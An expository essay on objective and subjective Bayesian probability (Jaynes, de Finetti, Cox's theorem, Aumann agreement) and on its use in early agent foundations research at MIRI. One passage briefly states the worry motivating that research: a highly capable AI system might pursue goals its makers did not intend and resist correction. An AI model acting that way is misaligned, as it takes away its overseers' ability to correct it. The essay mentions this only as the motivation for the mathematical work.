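# Objective and Subjective Probability in Early Agent Foundations Research

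## Two views of probability and the early agent foundations field

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision makers, which its practitioners hope will help people build advanced AI systems that behave reliably. A small group began the work in the 2000s at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and on the internet forums around it. They needed a theory of how an ideal reasoner handles uncertainty, and they took theirs largely from the American physicist Edwin T. Jaynes, who thought that a given body of information determines how probable anything is. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had worked out a rival account, in which two people with the same information can assign different probabilities without either making a mistake. The two accounts share most of their mathematics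 but differ on where the starting probabilities come from.

### An unknown coin

Suppose someone finds an unfamiliar old coin. Its metal may be uneven, and nobody present has seen it tossed. What is the probability that the next toss lands heads?

A frequentist takes probability to be the frequency with which events of some kind happen over many repetitions. A coin tossed in a given way has some frequency of heads, but someone who has just found the coin doesn't know it. The frequentist would therefore call the probability of heads unknown and toss the coin a few hundred times to estimate it. Even then, the frequency depends on which tosses count as the same kind, a problem Weisberg calls famous in *Varieties of Bayesianism*. The relevant tosses could be those of all coins, only worn coins, or only this coin. Jaynes liked to illustrate the problem with a physical example. Anyone who understands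 the conservation of angular momentum can learn to toss a coin with a twist, so that it wobbles without turning over, and can then predict every toss. The frequency of heads therefore depends at least as much on how the coin is tossed as on the coin itself.

Jaynes's own answer is one half. The finder's information treats heads and tails alike: swap the two names and the finder knows exactly as much as before. Jaynes required that equal states of knowledge get equal probabilities, so heads and tails must get the same number, and two equal numbers that add up to 1 are halves. The answer survives a piece of news that seems to refute it. Let a reliable friend report that the coin favours one side, without saying which. For the frequentist, one half is now the one value that cannot be right. For Jaynes it still is right, because the news bears on heads and tails equally. (It does matter for the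 second toss, since the first will then give a hint about which side the coin favours.)

De Finetti would ask the finder for the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If that price is 50 cents, the finder's probability of heads is 0.5. Another person might say 60 cents, on a hunch about old coins, and de Finetti would accept that as long as they priced the ticket for tails at 40 cents. He would not accept 60 cents for each, because anyone with those prices would pay $1.20 for two tickets that together return exactly $1.

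### Credence, coherence and conditioning

Jaynes and de Finetti were both Bayesians, meaning that they used the mathematics of probability to describe uncertain belief. A probability in this sense is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent if they follow a few rules: none is negative, a certainty gets 1, and the credence that one or the other of two mutually exclusive possibilities holds is the sum of the credences in each. For two one-dollar bets on opposite outcomes, prices of 60 and 40 cents are coherent, but 60 and 60 are not. Prices of 100 and 0 are also coherent, as is any other pair that adds up to a dollar.

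Evidence comes in through conditional probability. The credence in a hypothesis H given evidence E is the credence in both together, divided by the credence in E. Bayes's theorem rearranges this:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the reasoner's credence in H before the evidence arrives. Conditioning, also called a Bayesian update, is the rule that a reasoner who learns E and nothing more should replace P(H) with P(H | E).

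For example, suppose the finder considers only two possibilities, that the coin is fair or that it is lopsided and lands heads three times in four, and gives each a credence of 0.5. The credence in heads on the first toss is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.625. If the coin lands heads, then by Bayes's theorem the credence that it is lopsided rises to 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.625, or 0.6, and the credence in heads on the next toss rises to 0.65. A second person who sees the same toss but started with a credence of only 0.1 that the coin is lopsided raises that credence to about 0.14, and their credence in heads on the next toss is about 0.54.

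Both of them followed the rule exactly, but they still disagree because they started with different priors. More tosses shrink the gap. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the lopsided coin by 1.5 and each tail halves them, so a hundred tosses with seventy-five heads multiply the odds by about 480,000. That is enough to outweigh all but a few priors, though a prior of exactly 0 stays at 0 whatever happens. Bayesians have proved general theorems about this kind of convergence, but Weisberg doubts that they vindicate much. The best known ones guarantee success only in the infinite limit, and only with probability 1 according to the reasoner's own credences, which is little reassurance if those credences were bad to begin with.

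Jaynes used entropy to choose priors. The entropy of a set of credences p₁, p₂, … is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It is larger the more evenly the credences are spread. With logarithms to base 2, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 1 bit, credences of 0.9 and 0.1 have about 0.47 bits, and complete certainty has zero. When the information allows several sets of credences, Jaynes's rule of maximum entropy is to choose the one with the highest entropy. For the unknown coin, this again gives one half.

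### Probability in the mind

Jaynes and de Finetti both rejected the frequentist view that a coin's probability of landing heads describes the coin itself. De Finetti's preface to the 1974 English edition of *Theory of Probability* contains the sentence "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", in capitals, which Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part I)* singles out as its most iconic statement. De Finetti was rejecting the belief that probabilities exist in the world, not telling people to stop using them.

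Jaynes called that belief the mind projection fallacy and described two forms of it in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990). People mistake a product of their own imagination for a real property of nature, or they mistake their own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature. On Jaynes's account, statisticians commit the fallacy when they speak of "random" data as though randomness were a property like mass. One could write a hundred different computer programs that each completely determine the time of the next event from the times of the earlier ones, and all of them could produce the frequencies that textbooks associate with independent random events. An observer who did not know the program would have almost no chance of discovering it from the data, and might conclude that there was no rule to discover.

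A smaller example from the same essay shows why Jaynes wanted probabilities for single cases. Suppose the probability of at least eight successes in ten trials is 0.46. After six trials, only three have succeeded, so eight successes are now impossible. The frequentist can correctly reply that 0.46 only described many runs of ten trials, but it no longer helps a person who wants to know about this run.

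*Honesty in Inference*, American Scientist's review of Jaynes's book, contains a plausible explanation of why the probability of heads feels so much like a fact about the coin, which is that almost nothing a gambler could learn would change it. For example, the microscopic details of a toss differ between a full moon and a new moon, but about the same share of them lead to heads.

This view meets the most resistance in physics. According to Weisberg, most people who write on the subject take the probability that a uranium-238 atom will decay in the next ten minutes to be an objective fact about the atom. Jaynes called this the second form of the fallacy, arguing that experiments can fail to find a cause but can never show that there is none. That is true, but it only leaves room for a hidden cause and gives no reason to believe in one. Another objection, from thermal physics, applies to de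 Finetti as much as to Jaynes. If the probabilities in thermal physics are only somebody's credences, they explain why people expect ice cubes to melt in warm water, but not why the ice reliably melts.

A tossed coin is a simpler case, because ordinary mechanics governs the toss and someone with good enough measurements could predict it. Both men could accept what physicists say about atoms without changing their views about coins.

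### How much freedom a reasoner has

Jaynes and de Finetti both took probability to describe belief, but they disagreed about which beliefs are acceptable. Jaynes held that a probability describes the state of knowledge of an imaginary robot, or of anyone else who has the same information and reasons by the same requirements. A person who has the robot's information but reaches a different number has broken one of the requirements. This view, that a given state of information fixes, or nearly fixes, one correct set of credences, is called objective Bayesianism. De Finetti required only that credences be coherent and that people update them by conditioning when evidence arrives, which is called subjective Bayesianism.

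Frank Ramsey, a philosopher at Cambridge, reached a position similar to de Finetti's in 1926. The economist John Maynard Keynes had proposed that there are logical relations of probability between propositions, but Ramsey said he could not perceive any. Ramsey also saw two problems with measuring belief by bets for money. A dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so large stakes distort the measurement, and if the stakes are tiny, people may not bother to think about the bet.

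Ramsey's remedy was to measure belief and desire together. He started with a proposition that a person does not care about for its own sake, such as the fall of a coin, and two prizes, one better than the other. If the person does not mind whether the better prize goes with heads or with tails, their credence in heads is one half. Ramsey could then use that even gamble to assign each outcome a utility, a number for how much the person values it. Other credences follow from these utilities. Suppose a person values three outcomes at 10, 7 and 0, and is indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and a gamble that gives the best if it rains and the worst if it does not. Their credence in rain must be (7 − 0) / (10 − 0), or 0.7.

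In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage extended this idea by proposing axioms of consistency for preferences. He proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as if they have a unique set of credences and maximise expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by those credences. Real people regularly break the axioms. This did not trouble Savage, who regarded them as standards to live up to, but it leaves unclear what an inconsistent person's credences are.

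The subjective view allows a very wide range of credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a person who is certain that one particular sentence rules the universe. De Finetti's requirements allow this, provided that the person's other credences are consistent with it. Many who begin from coherence therefore add further requirements. Some require a credence above 0 for everything possible, which rules out such certainty but still allows a credence of 0.999 in the same absurd claim. Ramsey judged habits of opinion by their results, so a person who thinks yellow toadstools are unwholesome should hold that opinion with a credence equal to the share of yellow toadstools that are. Starting from the opposite side, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap looked for a single logical measure of how far evidence supports a hypothesis, but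 ended up with a family of measures that differ in how quickly they let a reasoner learn from experience.

Weisberg places these positions on a continuum. At one end, credences only have to be coherent. Each further rule excludes some credences, until at the other end only one set is left for each individual or situation. De Finetti is near the first end and Jaynes is near the second.

Jaynes and de Finetti also disagreed about infinite sets, an issue that has little to do with personal opinion. Jaynes raised it in the preface to *Probability Theory* (1996), where he recalled that the two systems looked very close at first, but that in the end "little more than a loose philosophical agreement" remained. He held that a whole number has no definite probability of being even until somebody specifies which sequence of finite sets leads up to the infinite one, and that different sequences can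 give any answer between 0 and 1. De Finetti thought that a fair lottery over all the whole numbers ought to be possible. Each number must then have probability 0 although together they have probability 1, so de Finetti gave up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite series of separate possibilities add up to the probability of the whole.

### Why the labels mislead

"Objective" and "subjective" can answer two different questions, which people often confuse. The first is whether a probability describes the world or somebody's state of knowledge. The second is whether people with the same information may assign different probabilities. Jaynes called probabilities subjective in the first sense, in that no physical experiment could measure them, and objective in the second, in that they do not depend on the personality of the user. De Finetti considered them subjective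 in both senses.

Whether people call Jaynes objective or subjective therefore depends on their own view of probability. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Bayesianism (Subjective or Objective)* observed that people who allow any prior call him "objective", while those who think a fair coin has a probability of one half no matter what anybody knows about it call him "subjective". The physicist Ralph Baierlein's 2004 review of Jaynes's book *Probability Theory* combines the two ideas, placing him in an "objective degree-of-belief" school. Weisberg warns that two writers can both claim to be objective and mean different things. Everyone agrees that people with different evidence may have different credences, but evidence may not be the only thing that properly bears on belief, and the writers may disagree about what else does.

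In what follows, "objective" and "subjective" Bayesianism refer only to the second question, whether the same information permits more than one set of credences.

### The early field

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. The institute was very small in its first years. Yudkowsky gained a readership through Overcoming Bias, a blog on human error and rationality that began in 2006 with him and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers, and then through LessWrong, the community forum that grew out of it in 2009. He had read Jaynes's book and urged others to read it. Jaynes died in 1998 with the manuscript unfinished, but the book was easy to get because drafts circulated on the web for years before a colleague, G. Larry Bretthorst, brought out the printed edition in 2003.

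LessWrong also hosted research. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed an influential decision theory there in 2009. From 2012 the institute invited mathematicians and programmers to workshops of a week or more, and in 2013 it took the name MIRI. Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff, Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and Abram Demski worked on its problems in these years and published much of their results as blog posts and technical reports. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein brought the work together in a research agenda with "agent foundations" in its title. The early period ends in 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a theory of credences about mathematical statements.

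These people wanted a mathematical description of an ideal reasoner, one that draws the best conclusions its information allows, whether or not any computer could run it. Jaynes's robot was already such a reasoner. Jaynes introduced it as an imaginary being whose brain "is to be designed by us", so that it reasons according to definite rules, and used it to keep arguments about human psychology out of probability theory. Readers who hoped to see a real artificial mind built could take the robot more literally.

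They wanted one because they worried that a system more capable than its makers might pursue goals its makers did not intend and resist correction. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that testing alone cannot remove this worry, because a capable search process finds solutions that nobody thought to test for. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead produced a radio, which used the tracks of a circuit board to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers.

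Soares and Fallenstein wanted researchers to know exactly what problem a system is meant to solve, and why its methods can be expected to solve it. Researchers can work on the first part before the system exists, but the second has to wait. Their model was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, since no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description makes clear what a practical chess program has to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of reasoning in general, and they regarded probability theory as a part of it that people already had. Probability theory defines ideal Bayesian inference, and without that definition it would be hard to say what a machine should approximate more and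 more closely.

This is an argument from analogy, and chess is a favorable case because it has fixed rules and a clear definition of winning. Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many fields working applications came before the theory. They claim only that certain pieces of theory ought to come first where a mistake could kill people.

Anyone who sets out to specify an ideal reasoner has to supply at least the following.

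1. A standard of correctness. When two reasoners have the same information and different credences, must one of them be wrong?
2. Rules for combining credences, and a reason why a reasoner should obey those rules and no others.
3. A prior, since conditioning has to start from something.
4. A treatment of logic. The standard theory gives every logical truth a credence of 1, and so assumes logical omniscience: the reasoner already knows every consequence of what it believes. No computer does.
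5. A rule for updating that still makes sense when thinking takes time, or when the truth is not among the hypotheses that the reasoner considers.
6. A way to get from credences and goals to a decision, even where other agents can predict the reasoner or run copies of it.

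## Deciding whether each state of information has one correct probability

Anyone who specifies an ideal reasoner has to decide early on whether two reasoners with the same information can reach different credences and both be right. Yudkowsky argued in several 2008 blog posts that they could not. The posts mostly take Jaynes's side, but the most careful of them also makes a concession that fits de Finetti's view, and it is not obvious that the two positions are compatible.

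### From a good idea to the only correct method

Yudkowsky was reasoning as a Bayesian before he read Jaynes. Yudkowsky's *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) starts with a puzzle about a mathematician who remarks in the street that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. How probable is it that both are boys? The standard answer is 1/3, because three of the four equally likely families include a boy and only one of those three has two. That is correct if somebody asked her whether she had a boy and she said yes. But here she volunteered the remark, and with one child of each sex she might just as well have mentioned the girl. Let p be the probability that a mother of one of each mentions the boy. The probability of two boys is then

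(1/4) / (1/4 + p/2) = 1 / (1 + 2p)

With p = 1 this is 1/3, and with p = 1/2 it is 1/2, which was Yudkowsky's answer. Someone objected that p is unknowable and "too subjective" to use. Yudkowsky replied that the objector had used a value for p anyway, namely 1.

That is a good reply to someone who hopes to do without p, but it doesn't determine what p should be. Yudkowsky set p at one half because he saw no reason for the mother to favour either child, and Jaynes would have done the same. De Finetti would also have accepted 0.8 from someone who suspects that parents like to mention their sons, which would make the answer about 0.38.

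At that stage Yudkowsky saw Bayes's theorem as only a tool, one of many he was collecting in the hope of building an AI. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who used Bayesian reasoning as the standard for measuring errors of human judgement, partly changed his view, and Jaynes's book completed the change. Jaynes would work a problem by several routes to show that all the legitimate ones gave the same result, and when other people had reached a different result he would find the step where they went wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that he found in Jaynes "Not an answer, but the answer," and he came to think of probability theory as a set of laws. A person who can't do the exact calculation may have to approximate it, but will do less well than the exact calculation would.

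He then applied this standard to AI. The people he argued with about making an AI friendly to humans all had different plans, often invented on the spot. When they said they didn't see why a plan would fail, they were only reporting their ignorance, and he decided that his own plans were no better. From then on he accepted a design only if he understood the problem well enough to see that it could not be solved any other way. He discarded his earlier theories and took up probability theory and decision theory, hoping to extend them to "reflectivity and self-modification", meaning a reasoner that can think about its own reasoning and rewrite its program.

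This goes well beyond what Jaynes had shown. Jaynes relied on a proof that only one set of rules for combining credences meets certain requirements. Nobody had a comparable proof about designs for a friendly AI, or much reason to expect that exactly one design is correct. The standard doesn't need such a proof to test whether a designer understands the problem. But there may be no uniquely correct design for a researcher to wait for.

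The story is also a recollection. Yudkowsky says he remembers his first steps only dimly, and he is not sure whether he read Jaynes before or after the day he realised how badly he had gone wrong. He trusts his memory for why things happened more than for the order in which they happened, but the book could have caused only what happened after he read it. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough* (2008), written a few months earlier, he put his study of Jaynes "around the time" of that realisation. Both posts draw on the same memory, so their agreement adds little evidence, and neither can establish how much the book caused.

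*Science Isn't Strict Enough* shows how strict Yudkowsky had become. Suppose 1% of the women who come for breast cancer screening have the disease, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and 99 without it will test positive, so the probability of cancer after a positive test is 8/107, or 7.5%. Yudkowsky insists that the rational estimate is 7.5%, not 7.4% or 7.6%. De Finetti would have agreed, as would any Bayesian who accepted those figures, because the problem supplies every number needed. Later in the post, Yudkowsky makes the disputed claim that people who can't look up a prior still don't get to choose it freely. He says they have "a new guessing problem", which they must solve as well as they can, and this assumes that there is a right answer to guess.

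### The lottery argument

Yudkowsky's *Probability is Subjectively Objective* (2008) tries to explain how a probability can exist only in the mind and still have a right value. It begins with a calculator that displays 5 when somebody types 2 + 3. The calculator is working out what 2 + 3 equals, which is a different question from what it will display. If a cosmic ray hits a transistor and the display reads 6, two apples and three apples still make five. If the ray instead hits a neuron in someone's brain, that person may come to believe that the answer is 7, and will be surprised when they count the apples. A thought can therefore happen inside a head and be about something that no change inside the head would alter.

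The probability a person gives an event depends on what they know. Someone who tosses a coin and covers it gives heads a probability of one half, while a friend who glimpsed it might say 0.6, although the coin has already landed. But if a lottery sells a hundred million tickets and one of them will win, can a ticket's owner make the probability of winning whatever they like?

Yudkowsky first considers the reply that nobody would want to change their credence, because by their own lights they would do worse. One can make this precise by scoring a forecast with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A person whose credence in winning is p, and who announces q, expects a score of

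p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is highest when q = p. With natural logarithms, a person whose credence is one in a hundred million expects a score of almost exactly 0 for announcing that number and about −2.3 for announcing 0.9. But now take somebody who was born with a credence of 0.9 in winning. They expect about −0.33 for announcing 0.9, and about −16.6 for announcing one in a hundred million. Each of them has an excellent reason to stay put, and it is the same reason, so it can't show which of them is right.

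Buying a ticket doesn't settle the matter either, because whether it wins or loses doesn't show which probability was right beforehand. One might want to repeat the lottery a hundred times, so Yudkowsky switches to a question that allows no repetition, whether the ten trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 4. He believed nobody had computed it yet. A person who refused to assign a probability to this might pass up excellent bets, such as risking $1 to win $1,000 if the digit isn't 4.

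The two ticket owners still disagree about the probability of winning, and about what to pay for a ticket, even if they state the background information behind their probabilities. Jaynes advised people always to write P(A | I) rather than P(A), where I is the background information. Yudkowsky writes Q in place of I. One owner can then say that P(win | Q₁) is one in a hundred million, the other that P(win | Q₂) is 0.9, and each can check the other's arithmetic and find it correct. They can't settle the disagreement by asking how probable Q₁ and Q₂ are, because they would need another prior to answer.

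Yudkowsky concludes that people judge priors with the prior they have, and that nothing is wrong with this. They will think that most other possible priors are mistaken. Some of those priors are better than theirs because they give more probability to what will happen, but nobody can tell in advance which. He holds that the probability of winning really is one in a hundred million, and he would answer "Good luck with that" to the person who says 0.9.

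### Whether the two halves fit together

Yudkowsky follows Jaynes in saying that the ticket has one correct probability whatever other minds may think. He concedes to de Finetti that every judgement of a prior uses a prior, and that someone born with a different prior would be just as confident.

The two positions are consistent with each other. People can only check a sum with a brain or machine that might be faulty, but that doesn't mean sums have several right answers. In arithmetic, though, people can detect the fault by proving the result or counting apples. Yudkowsky suggests that probability might also be an ideal computation that minds try to approximate, but admits that the computation a person considers ideal depends on their prior. Someone who expected complicated explanations to succeed more often than simple ones would recommend an ideal that matched that expectation. Nothing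 in the argument then favours one ideal over another, and the owner with a credence of 0.9 could make the same argument with the two numbers exchanged.

So the concession doesn't contradict the claim that there is one correct prior, but the essay doesn't support that claim. It does refute the idea that people who see where their prior came from must consider everyone else's equally good, which de Finetti didn't believe either. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, describes de Finetti's probabilities as coherent degrees of expectation. A person who expects to lose the lottery will act on that expectation, so de Finetti would have been willing to sell the optimist a ticket on the dollar for 90 cents.

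Yudkowsky uses the letter Q in two senses, which helps to hide the gap. He introduces it as background information, which Jaynes wrote as I, but in the example of the two ticket owners, Q₁ and Q₂ are their priors. If a prior counts as part of a person's information, then "the same information gives the same probability" is true of everyone, including de Finetti, since two people with the same prior and the same evidence will agree. Jaynes's claim was stronger because he meant information in the ordinary sense. Both owners know how many tickets there are and nothing about which will win, and Jaynes would say that this knowledge already rules out the optimist's 0.9.

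A lottery is also an easy case for Jaynes. Nobody can coherently give every ticket a probability of 0.9, because the probabilities of a hundred million tickets have to add up to 1. The optimist has to give 0.9 to one ticket and divide the remaining 0.1 among all the others, with no information that distinguishes the chosen ticket. De Finetti's rules allow that, but it looks arbitrary to almost everybody. Most questions don't divide into interchangeable possibilities, so a person who asks for the right prior on whether a new kind of machine will work can't find it by counting them.

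### What Jaynes wrote

Yudkowsky reports that Jaynes recognised only one correct prior for a given state of partial information, and this accurately describes Jaynes's aim. The basic requirement of the theory in *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) is that two problems with the same prior information get the same prior probabilities. Jaynes was arguing against Savage, who had said that people could violate this requirement without being unreasonable. To Jaynes, a theory that offered many priors for one state of knowledge belonged to psychology and had "no place in applied statistics". He accepted that experts can have useful prior knowledge. An engineer who has calculated the stresses and rate of wear in a machine may know as much about its reliability as any experiment could reveal. But Jaynes thought the analysis should use the engineer's data, not the fact that the engineer holds an opinion.

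In 1968, however, Jaynes's methods applied only to testable information, which he defined as information that any proposed prior either clearly agrees with or clearly doesn't. For example, "the quantity is less than 6" is testable. A report that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might exceed 100 isn't testable, and Jaynes knew of no way to put it into the mathematics, although it may be relevant if Jones is wise. Even testable information might not be enough to determine a unique prior. If we are told that there is at least a 90% probability that a quantity exceeds 10, Jaynes admitted, it is unclear how this could lead to a unique prior.

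In *Some random observations* (1985), Jaynes blamed the remaining difficulties with maximum entropy, his main rule for choosing priors, on conventional training and predicted that they would disappear in time. Yet in the preface to his last book he wrote that when information is extremely vague it may be hard even to list the possibilities, and that there is "room for much new creative thought here". A reader who concluded from his work that every state of information has one correct probability therefore mistook a research goal, which Jaynes had reached in some well-defined problems, for a general result.

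Jaynes's best-known remarks about de Finetti, in the same preface, concern their dispute over infinite sets, where he thought de Finetti had opened "a Pandora's box of useless and unnecessary paradoxes". They do not criticize de Finetti for letting people choose their priors. The passage is also in Jaynes's draft of March 1996, so the colleague who prepared the book after his death did not add it. Jaynes valued de Finetti's mathematics enough to give one of his theorems a section of the book. An appendix goes further than the preface and objects to basing probability on coherence at all. Velupillai, in *de Finetti's theory of probability and its Jaynesian critique*, describes Jaynes's grounds as aesthetic, strategic and pragmatic, and argues that the criticism is misguided.

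Yudkowsky also writes that, "if I recall correctly", Jaynes once called himself a "subjective-objective" Bayesian. Jaynes comes close to this in his 1968 article, where he calls priors necessarily "subjective" in one sentence and requires them to be completely "objective" in the next, giving the words the same meanings as in his book. But he is describing priors there and doesn't combine the words into a name for himself. The label is a fair summary of his view, but the claim that he used it relies on Yudkowsky's memory.

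### When people who share their evidence disagree

If each state of information has one correct probability, two people who still disagree after sharing all their information can't both be right. Until they have shared it all, the same news can move their opinions in opposite directions. Suppose two listeners each have a credence of 0.5 that a food additive is dangerous, and a commentator announces that it is. One listener thinks the commentator is right nine times in ten and moves to 0.9, while the other thinks the commentator is wrong nine times in ten and moves to 0.1. Jaynes pointed out that probability theory predicts such cases, and he could explain this one by saying that the listeners had different information about the commentator.

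The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, update by conditioning on what each has learned, and have common knowledge of their resulting credences in some event, then those credences are equal. This holds even if the two have learned different things. Common knowledge means that both know the credences, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

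The coin from earlier is either fair or lands heads three times in four. Ann and Bob both start with a credence of 0.5 that it is lopsided. Ann sees one toss, which lands heads, and moves to 0.6. Bob sees a different toss, which lands tails, and moves to 1/3. They tell each other these numbers but not what they saw. Each can work out what the other saw, and both arrive at 3/7, or about 0.43.

For the general proof, let M be everything that is common knowledge between them. Ann might have learned any of several things compatible with M. Her credence is common knowledge, so it would have been the same whichever she had learned. Her credence given M alone is an average over those cases, so it equals her actual credence. Bob's credence given M alone likewise equals his actual credence. They have the same prior, so their credences given M are the same, and their actual credences must therefore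 be equal.

The last step fails if the priors differ. If Bob starts with a credence of only 0.1 that the coin is lopsided, and Ann knows this, then after they have exchanged everything, Ann's credence is still about 0.43 but Bob's is about 0.08. Each knows the other's evidence and can find no mistake in the other's arithmetic, and they can disagree indefinitely. For Jaynes, the common prior needs no separate assumption, at least for ideal reasoners, because they have the same information before any evidence arrives. For de Finetti, Aumann's theorem applies only to people who already agreed at the start.

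Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's early co-writer on Overcoming Bias, tried to show in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that differing priors need a special kind of explanation. Imagine a brother who inherited a gene for optimism and a sister who inherited one for pessimism, so that they have different priors about whether a new business will succeed. Both accept that chance decided who got which gene, and that this chance had nothing to do with the business. Hanson asks each of them to consider what they would believe if they didn't yet know which priors they would have. He calls these beliefs a pre-prior, and he requires that

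prior(E) = pre-prior(E | everybody's priors)

for every event E. In other words, a person's actual prior should be what the pre-prior recommends once they learn who received which prior. The siblings can't both meet this condition. If the genes are irrelevant to the business, learning who got which gene should not change anybody's credence in its success, and the brother would have to hold the same prior whichever gene he had inherited. To defend his optimism, he has to believe that his own prior would have been different only if the chances of success had been different too, and that his sister's prior had no such connection with the facts. She has to believe the reverse. People with different priors who meet Hanson's condition must therefore also disagree about where their priors came from.

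On this view, Yudkowsky would have to say more than "Good luck with that", because he would have to explain why his prior came from a better source than the optimist's. That is easy to explain for a lottery, but it may not be for a question about machines that nobody has built.

A subjectivist can answer that Hanson's requirement goes beyond coherence. The economist Stephen Morris had already argued in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995) that rationality alone does not require people to share a prior. The brother never held a pre-prior. He has been optimistic for as long as he has had opinions, so he never accepted earlier bets that he would now regret. If he does invent a pre-prior, it is another prior, and his sister may hold a different one. Hanson's conclusion allows for that, since people who dispute the origins of their priors can go on disagreeing. But if the brother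 admits that his optimism was a genetic accident, he has no reason to offer for trusting his prior over his sister's, even though he is coherent.

This answer's claim that there is no earlier stage is much weaker for an artificial reasoner. Somebody chooses its prior before it has any beliefs, and that person already has credences about the world the machine will face. The pre-prior is then an actual person's opinion, and it makes sense to ask whether the prior they install agrees with it. Two designers can still have different opinions and install different priors without either breaking de Finetti's rules.

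## Justifying the rules of probability: Cox's theorem and betting arguments

The optimist who gives one lottery ticket a credence of 0.9 can still obey the rules of probability. Both sides have so far taken those rules for granted, but they need a justification too. Frequencies obey them automatically, because a frequency is one count divided by another. Degrees of belief aren't ratios of counts, so Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, reasonably asks on behalf of the frequentists why they should follow the same rules.

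Jaynes justified the rules of probability with a theorem that the American physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, and de Finetti justified them with an argument about bets. Early agent foundations researchers used both, along with Savage's argument from preferences.

### Jaynes's requirements for the robot

In *Plausible Reasoning*, the opening chapter of his book, Jaynes lists what he wants from his imaginary robot:

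1. It represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers.
2. Its reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense. For example, if some news makes B more plausible and doesn't change how plausible A would be given B, then "A and B" can't become less plausible.
3. If it can reach a conclusion by more than one route, every route gives the same result.
4. It uses all the relevant evidence it has.
5. It gives equal plausibilities in equal states of knowledge.

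Jaynes thought real numbers were practically unavoidable, since a physical machine has to store a plausibility as a voltage, a binary number or something similar. He claimed that the whole list of conditions leaves only one possible set of rules for reasoning.

The requirement about equal states of knowledge summarizes objective Bayesianism. Jaynes doesn't use it when he derives the rules for combining plausibilities, so de Finetti could have accepted the derivation and still let people choose their priors.

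### Deriving the product and sum rules

A|C denotes the plausibility of A given C. The robot needs a way to work out AB|C, the plausibility of "A and B" given C. It can't do this from A|C and B|C alone. Hosni and Landes (2023) give a quick proof in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*. Let A and not-A each have probability 1/2. Then "A and A" has probability 1/2 while "A and not-A" has probability 0, although the inputs are 1/2 and 1/2 in both cases.

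Jaynes's robot therefore takes two steps. It judges B given C, and then A given both B and C:

AB|C = F(A|BC, B|C)

where F is some function, as yet unknown. Common sense requires F to be continuous and to increase when either input does. With three propositions, the robot can group A with B first or B with C first. Both routes have to give the same result, so

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

which is called the associativity equation. Multiplication satisfies it. So does addition, which would suit a robot that stored plausibilities on a logarithmic scale from minus infinity up to 0.

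Cox proved that every acceptable F is multiplication on some scale. He differentiated the equation and found that the ratio of F's two slopes must have the form r·H(x)/H(y), where r is a constant and H is a function of one variable. Integrating 1/H gives the logarithm of a new function w, and putting w back into the equation forces r to equal 1. The result is the product rule:

w(AB|C) = w(A|BC) × w(B|C)

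For the robot with the logarithmic scale, w is the exponential function. Common sense then requires w to be 1 for certainty, and by convention w is 0 for impossibility.

The sum rule comes from negation. Suppose that w for not-A is always some decreasing function S of w for A. The product rule gives two ways to calculate the same conjunction, and they agree only if

x·S(S(y)/x) = y·S(S(x)/y)

The solutions are S(x) = (1 − xᵐ)^(1/m) for any positive m. If we define p = wᵐ, the product rule still holds for p, and the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1. The choice of m doesn't matter, because it only relabels the scale. "And" and "not" are enough to build every other logical combination, so the robot needs no further rules of this kind.

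### What the derivation assumes

Jaynes takes his requirements to imply more than they state. He assumes that F is smooth enough to differentiate, which is harmless because the mathematician János Aczél solved the associativity equation without that assumption, in an eleven-page proof. His assumption that logically equivalent propositions always get the same plausibility is stronger. It amounts to logical omniscience, because it applies even when proving the equivalence takes immense labour.

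Using a single number is more controversial. It implies that the robot can compare the plausibility of any two propositions. Glenn Shafer, who developed a rival theory of "belief functions", preferred two numbers, one for belief in a proposition and one for belief in its negation, which need not add up to 1. Somebody who knows nothing about whether there is life around the star Sirius can then assign a belief of 0 to both life and no life. A Bayesian who divides the probability equally between those two possibilities gets 1/2 for life, but dividing it equally among life, planets without life, and no planets gives 1/3.

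Van Horn replies that a person who makes the longer list knows that life needs planets, and therefore has different information. This answers the charge of inconsistency but gives little help to someone who wants to know the right probability. Van Horn concedes that Bayesians have many methods for representing ignorance and do not agree on which to use.

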